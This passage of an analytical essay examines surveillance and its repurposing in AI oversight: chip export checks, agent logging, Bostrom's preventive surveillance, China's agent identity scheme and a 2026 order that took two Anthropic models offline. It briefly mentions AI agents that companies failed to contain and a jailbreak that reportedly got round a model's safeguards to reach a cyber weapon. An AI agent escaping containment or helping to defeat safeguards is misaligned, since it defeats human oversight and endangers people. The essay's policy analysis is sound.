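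OpenAI accepted lawful use and negotiated limits within it. It says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Altman announced added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, which addresses the gap Amodei had pointed to. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and with cleared staff involved. If those terms work, they may restrain the Pentagon more than a refusal that sends it to another supplier.

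Their weak point is the word "intentional", since an agency can collect Americans' data while looking for foreigners, as happens under Section 702. The work is also classified, so nobody outside the government and OpenAI can check what analysts ask a model. By comparison, outsiders learned how police used Flock's cameras because towns released the search logs.

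## Monitoring built to oversee AI

Companies and governments also monitor AI systems and the people who build and use them, to detect danger or check compliance with rules. An exporter may have to find out who owns the data centre buying its chips, and a company whose AI agents write software may log everything the agents do. Few people oppose these aims. Most of this monitoring is new or only proposed, so it has little history to examine, and many of the other uses people fear are conjecture.

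People argue for monitoring AI because outsiders usually can't see how a company tests its models or what its agents do on its own computers. After companies failed to contain some of their agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a clearer view of how companies use AI internally. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, prefers voluntary arrangements. It points out that a centre in the US Commerce Department already tests models before release by agreement with developers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. However, a company can withdraw from a voluntary test, including when the result is most important.

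### Bostrom's argument for preventive surveillance

A much more far-reaching argument comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but that was luck. The argument runs as follows:

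1. Continued research may produce a technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction with materials that are easy to find.
2. Once people know how to do this, nobody can make the knowledge disappear.
3. Some people would use it whatever the punishment. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, which is over 8,000 people worldwide.
4. States could then prevent catastrophe only by watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone was preparing it.

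Nick Bostrom counts an event as a catastrophe if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income.

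Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether states should build such a surveillance system. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone more guarded. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often overlook how conditional the claim is.

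Some critics reject Bostrom's premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep developing. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The rarity of the motive is less reassuring than it seems, because even if only one person in a hundred million wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be about 80 such people. The argument about technological development is stronger, but a government that wanted to halt a line of research would probably have to monitor researchers.

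The system could also be repurposed, and Bostrom's own cost estimate includes some repurposing. He suggests that the system would plausibly pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, even if it never prevented a catastrophe. Yet he also says his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. A tag that records everything would be just as useful for finding shoplifters or dissidents as for finding mass murderers. In some of his scenarios, states would also have to build the system before anyone made the dangerous discovery. It might then not be needed for its original purpose for years, while the agencies running it looked for other uses.

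AI oversight rarely requires anything like this. Bostrom himself describes a more targeted approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody else could buy the machines that make it. AI has a similar bottleneck, since developers train the most capable models on large numbers of specialised chips that few companies make. Regulators can therefore watch some companies instead of the whole population. If dangerous abilities come to need much less compute, this advantage will disappear and the argument for watching individuals will get stronger.

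### What the monitoring collects

Identity checks on buyers of compute now have some legal force. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop companies in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, from getting advanced chips through data centres elsewhere. As Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences. The department issued the rule without the usual public comment period.

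The resulting records would show who is buying computing power and who is behind those buyers. A government could use that information as leverage in a trade dispute or to investigate a customer for something unrelated to AI, though both uses are conjecture.

Location verification is still a proposal. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has smuggled them to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip itself as the options. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him "of course we can do this", though the company never put it in writing. In mid-November, lawmakers were considering adding the Act to the annual defence bill.

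Governments also want reports of accidents and access to new models before their public release. An incident report may name the customer whose request led to the accident, or the employee who noticed it. A prosecutor or a competitor's lawyer might find that information useful, and employees might then write less candid reports. This is also conjecture, but accident investigators in any field face the same difficulty in getting people to admit mistakes.

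The US government's early access to AI models has reportedly gained a second use. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review, lasting up to 30 days, in which agencies look for cyber and other national security risks. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had made before. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. If a model is good at hacking, giving trusted users access first can be a sensible precaution, because they can repair their systems before attackers get the model. Letting officials choose those users would also let them favour some businesses over others.

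Companies monitor their own and their customers' AI agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes the usual industry practice of registering every agent, tying it to a verified person or organisation and keeping a continuous record of what it does. Such a record also covers the staff who direct the agents. It can show what an engineer asked for, when, and how often the work had to be redone, so a manager could use it to judge the engineer's performance or find out who had talked to a journalist.

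Safety records also include customer data. Anthropic required customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this hurt its dealings with customers. A court could presumably order a company to keep such records and hand them over, as one did with ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case.

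| Monitoring | What it collects | Who holds it | Plausible second use | Has this happened? | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on compute buyers | Customers' identity and ownership | Exporters, chip factories, data centres | Trade pressure, unrelated investigations | Conjecture | US interim rule, November 2026 |
| Chip location | Country or exact position | Depends on the method chosen | Mapping other countries' data centres | Conjecture | Bill in Congress |
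| Incident reports | What went wrong and who was involved | Company, then regulator | Lawsuits, unrelated prosecutions | Conjecture | Required by some US states; no general federal duty |
| Access before release | Models, test results, launch plans | Company and government agencies | Choosing which businesses get new models | Reported; White House denies approving releases | Voluntary under the June order |
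| Company monitoring of agents | Agents' actions, staff instructions, customer data | AI company or employer | Judging staff, evidence in lawsuits | Conjecture for agent logs; has happened with chat logs | Mostly contracts and company policy, within privacy and employment law |
| Agent identity | Owner's identity and the agent's calls | In China, two agencies and the services called | Tracing owners over minor matters | Conjecture | Voluntary in China; launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |

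Most of these records cover customers or employees at work. They include far fewer people than street camera recordings do, and a data centre's purchase history reveals less about anyone's private life than a medical file does. Agent identity records may become an exception if millions of people use AI agents to book appointments and manage money.

### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

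The clearest case of repurposing in AI oversight so far involves a legal power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it to only a handful of partners. It later released Fable 5, which was built on Mythos and had safeguards to keep the public from using its hacking abilities. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, including people living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned the models off for everyone.

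#### The government's reasons

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls that followed (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The White House described the order as a last resort, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

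Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could find them without a jailbreak. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

If Sacks was right about the danger, waiting for Congress to write such a statute would have been irresponsible. Outsiders can't judge whether he was right, because the two sides disagreed about the facts and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

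#### How well the power fitted

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

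Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with the letter's legal basis. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign national in the world and didn't say what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a closer fit.

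The other problem is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein still considers the legal theory plausible on its face.

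Rozenshtein points out that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It had mostly used them to keep chips from particular foreign buyers, but here it used them to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, over a suspected weakness in the product's safeguards. That counts as repurposing, even though the general aim was still national security. It doesn't fit Koops's definition of function creep very well, because the change was sudden and widely noticed.

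The episode is weaker evidence that monitoring data gets put to other uses. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but nothing published shows that officials misused what they learned from the tests. Stopping a model because a safety test found it dangerous would also be an intended use of the test.

#### What critics concluded

Some critics believe the government wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Retaliation is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several of President Trump's advisers had publicly attacked the company. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. However, the warning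 reportedly came from a company that had invested in Anthropic, and the government says it asked for a repair first. Anthropic had also described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely, so officials had some reason to take the risk seriously.

An easier criticism to document is that the Commerce letter contradicted the executive order signed ten days earlier, which had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed exactly that, with even less process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar case, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

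Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then the order had probably affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. OpenAI agreed to the limit voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. A tech industry source told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

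The administration reportedly finished its rules for the voluntary review in early August but had not published them by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Koops's test depends on knowing a system's proper activity. Because the government has kept the full description of that activity secret, outsiders cannot tell which uses of early access would count as new.

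### Answering one question and no more

A regulator often needs only a short answer, such as whether a chip is in a forbidden country or whether a company trained a model above some size. Structured transparency refers to arrangements that give an authorised person a particular answer while keeping the rest of the data hidden. These arrangements must protect the underlying records, limit what the answer reveals, let the recipient check that it is true, and set rules about who may ask what. Apple's abandoned photo scanner was partly an attempt at this, since the company's servers could not open anything until an account passed a threshold of matches.

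#### One chip, checked two ways

Suppose a data centre in Singapore buys 10,000 advanced chips, and the American government wants to know whether any have gone to China. The Chip Security Act, as Rehman (2026) quotes it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calls for a way to verify "whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", which is a yes-or-no question. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the method, and periodic audits at the buyer's site are among the options.

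A timed signal could also show that a chip is not in mainland China. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there, and the exchange does not reveal which building, or even which country, it is in.

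The table compares a check like this four times a year with a system that records each chip's exact position every minute.

| | Check four times a year | Exact position every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Records per chip per year | 4 | 525,600 |
| Records for 10,000 chips | 40,000 | About 5.3 billion |
| Content of each record | Whether the chip could be on the Chinese mainland | Coordinates and time |
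| What else the holder learns | Very little | Addresses of data centres, when they open and when equipment moves |
| Average wait before a diversion shows up | About six weeks | About a minute |
| Help in finding a missing chip | None | A great deal |

Most of the 5.3 billion records would be nearly worthless for enforcement, because a chip in a rack stays where it is. Together, the records would map another country's computing facilities in detail. Spy agencies and military planners would want that map, and the host government might refuse the chips because of it. The danger is mainly to companies and states, and much less to individuals, because the chips don't track people's movements.

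Exact tracking would detect smuggling much sooner and could lead investigators to the right building. A reasonable compromise would be to run the coarse check routinely and send an inspector only when a chip fails it or doesn't reply. Monthly checks would cut the average wait for the next check to about two weeks and still produce only 12 records per chip each year.

The choice of hardware matters as much as the rule governing its use. If chips can report their exact position but the law lets officials ask only which country they are in, a later government can get continuous tracking by changing the law. Volokh's point about cost applies, since the expensive part would already be in place. A chip that can only answer a timed signal reveals less about its location, although many servers querying it often could still narrow down where it is.

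#### Proofs about computation

Cryptography can extend the same idea to what a company does with its chips. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A regulator might use one to check whether a training run stayed below a legal limit on compute:

1. The company records the run and gives the regulator a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the records without disclosing them.
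2. The regulator asks whether the total was below the limit.
3. The company sends its answer, with a proof that the answer follows from the records it committed to.
4. The regulator checks the proof and never sees the model, the training data or the names of customers.

Proving a simple total this way is feasible, but proving every step of training a large model generally takes far more computation than the training itself, so regulators would probably have to settle for summaries or samples. They would also need independent assurance that the underlying records were accurate.

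Proofs can be used to answer improper questions as well as proper ones. Once a company has committed to detailed records, a regulator could ask for proofs about other matters, such as which languages a model learned or whether it trained on a banned book. Even narrow answers might serve censorship. Jain and colleagues' experiment with image scanners points to a related limit. A proof that a scanner ran the approved software would have been valid for their models, but would not have revealed that the software had also learned to recognise one person's face. Someone therefore has to examine the program as well as the proof, and lawmakers need to set a fixed list of permitted questions.

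### China's split-knowledge scheme for agents

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* addresses the narrower question of whether an AI agent belongs to a real, verified person or organisation. China's system is meant to let a business check this without learning who the owner is. Several of the paper's authors work for the state bodies involved, so they know the design well but are not independent judges of it.

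An individual owner first proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number in place of the owner's name. The center links that number to the owner's agents and issues each agent a credential. When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, the agent shows proof of its credential, and the service keeps a record of the call.

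The ministry therefore knows who the person is and the center knows which agents they own, but neither can link the two alone. To identify an owner, a legal authority has to compel the center to give up the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. A thief or a dishonest official at one of the two bodies would get only half of what they needed, whereas a single database would give them all of it.

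The protection against businesses is strong. Against the state it is much weaker, for reasons the authors set out themselves:

- Both bodies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both.
- Each body keeps its own log of requests, but nobody can combine the two to audit a complete trace.
- The system does not tell owners when someone has identified them.
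- The center can connect all of one person's agents into a single profile, which is one further request away from a name.
- On a formal government request, the center can revoke the credentials behind a person's agents. The authors have not settled which agencies may ask or how an owner could appeal.

They state the harshest reading of their own design, that it amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They respond that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the authority that traces owners, and decline to say whether China meets that condition.

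A cryptographic alternative would split the ability to identify an owner among several parties, so that an owner could be traced only if enough of them cooperated. The paper concedes that this would resist abuse better, but adds that the state would probably appoint those parties too, so their independence would still depend on institutions.

Registration is voluntary under current Chinese law. But owners will feel more pressure to register as more services require a credential, much as Singaporeans needed TraceTogether to enter a shopping centre before any general law required them to carry it. If registration became compulsory, someone would have to reassess the whole scheme, according to the paper.

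No protocol can stop lawmakers from widening the grounds for tracing, so the paper proposes an independent oversight body with real powers, periodic review with sunset clauses, and published totals of how often authorities trace an owner. It presents these as institutional reforms that the system still needs.

The paper also promises to report the number of traces after the launch, if government data rules allow it, and not to treat a low number as vindication. A low number could mean that the system deters misuse, that few people have joined, or that the system is too new to have attracted much crime. The total would also not show whether traces had shifted from murder cases to unpaid fines. To show that, the authorities would have to publish the reason for each trace, as Flock's camera logs did for police searches.
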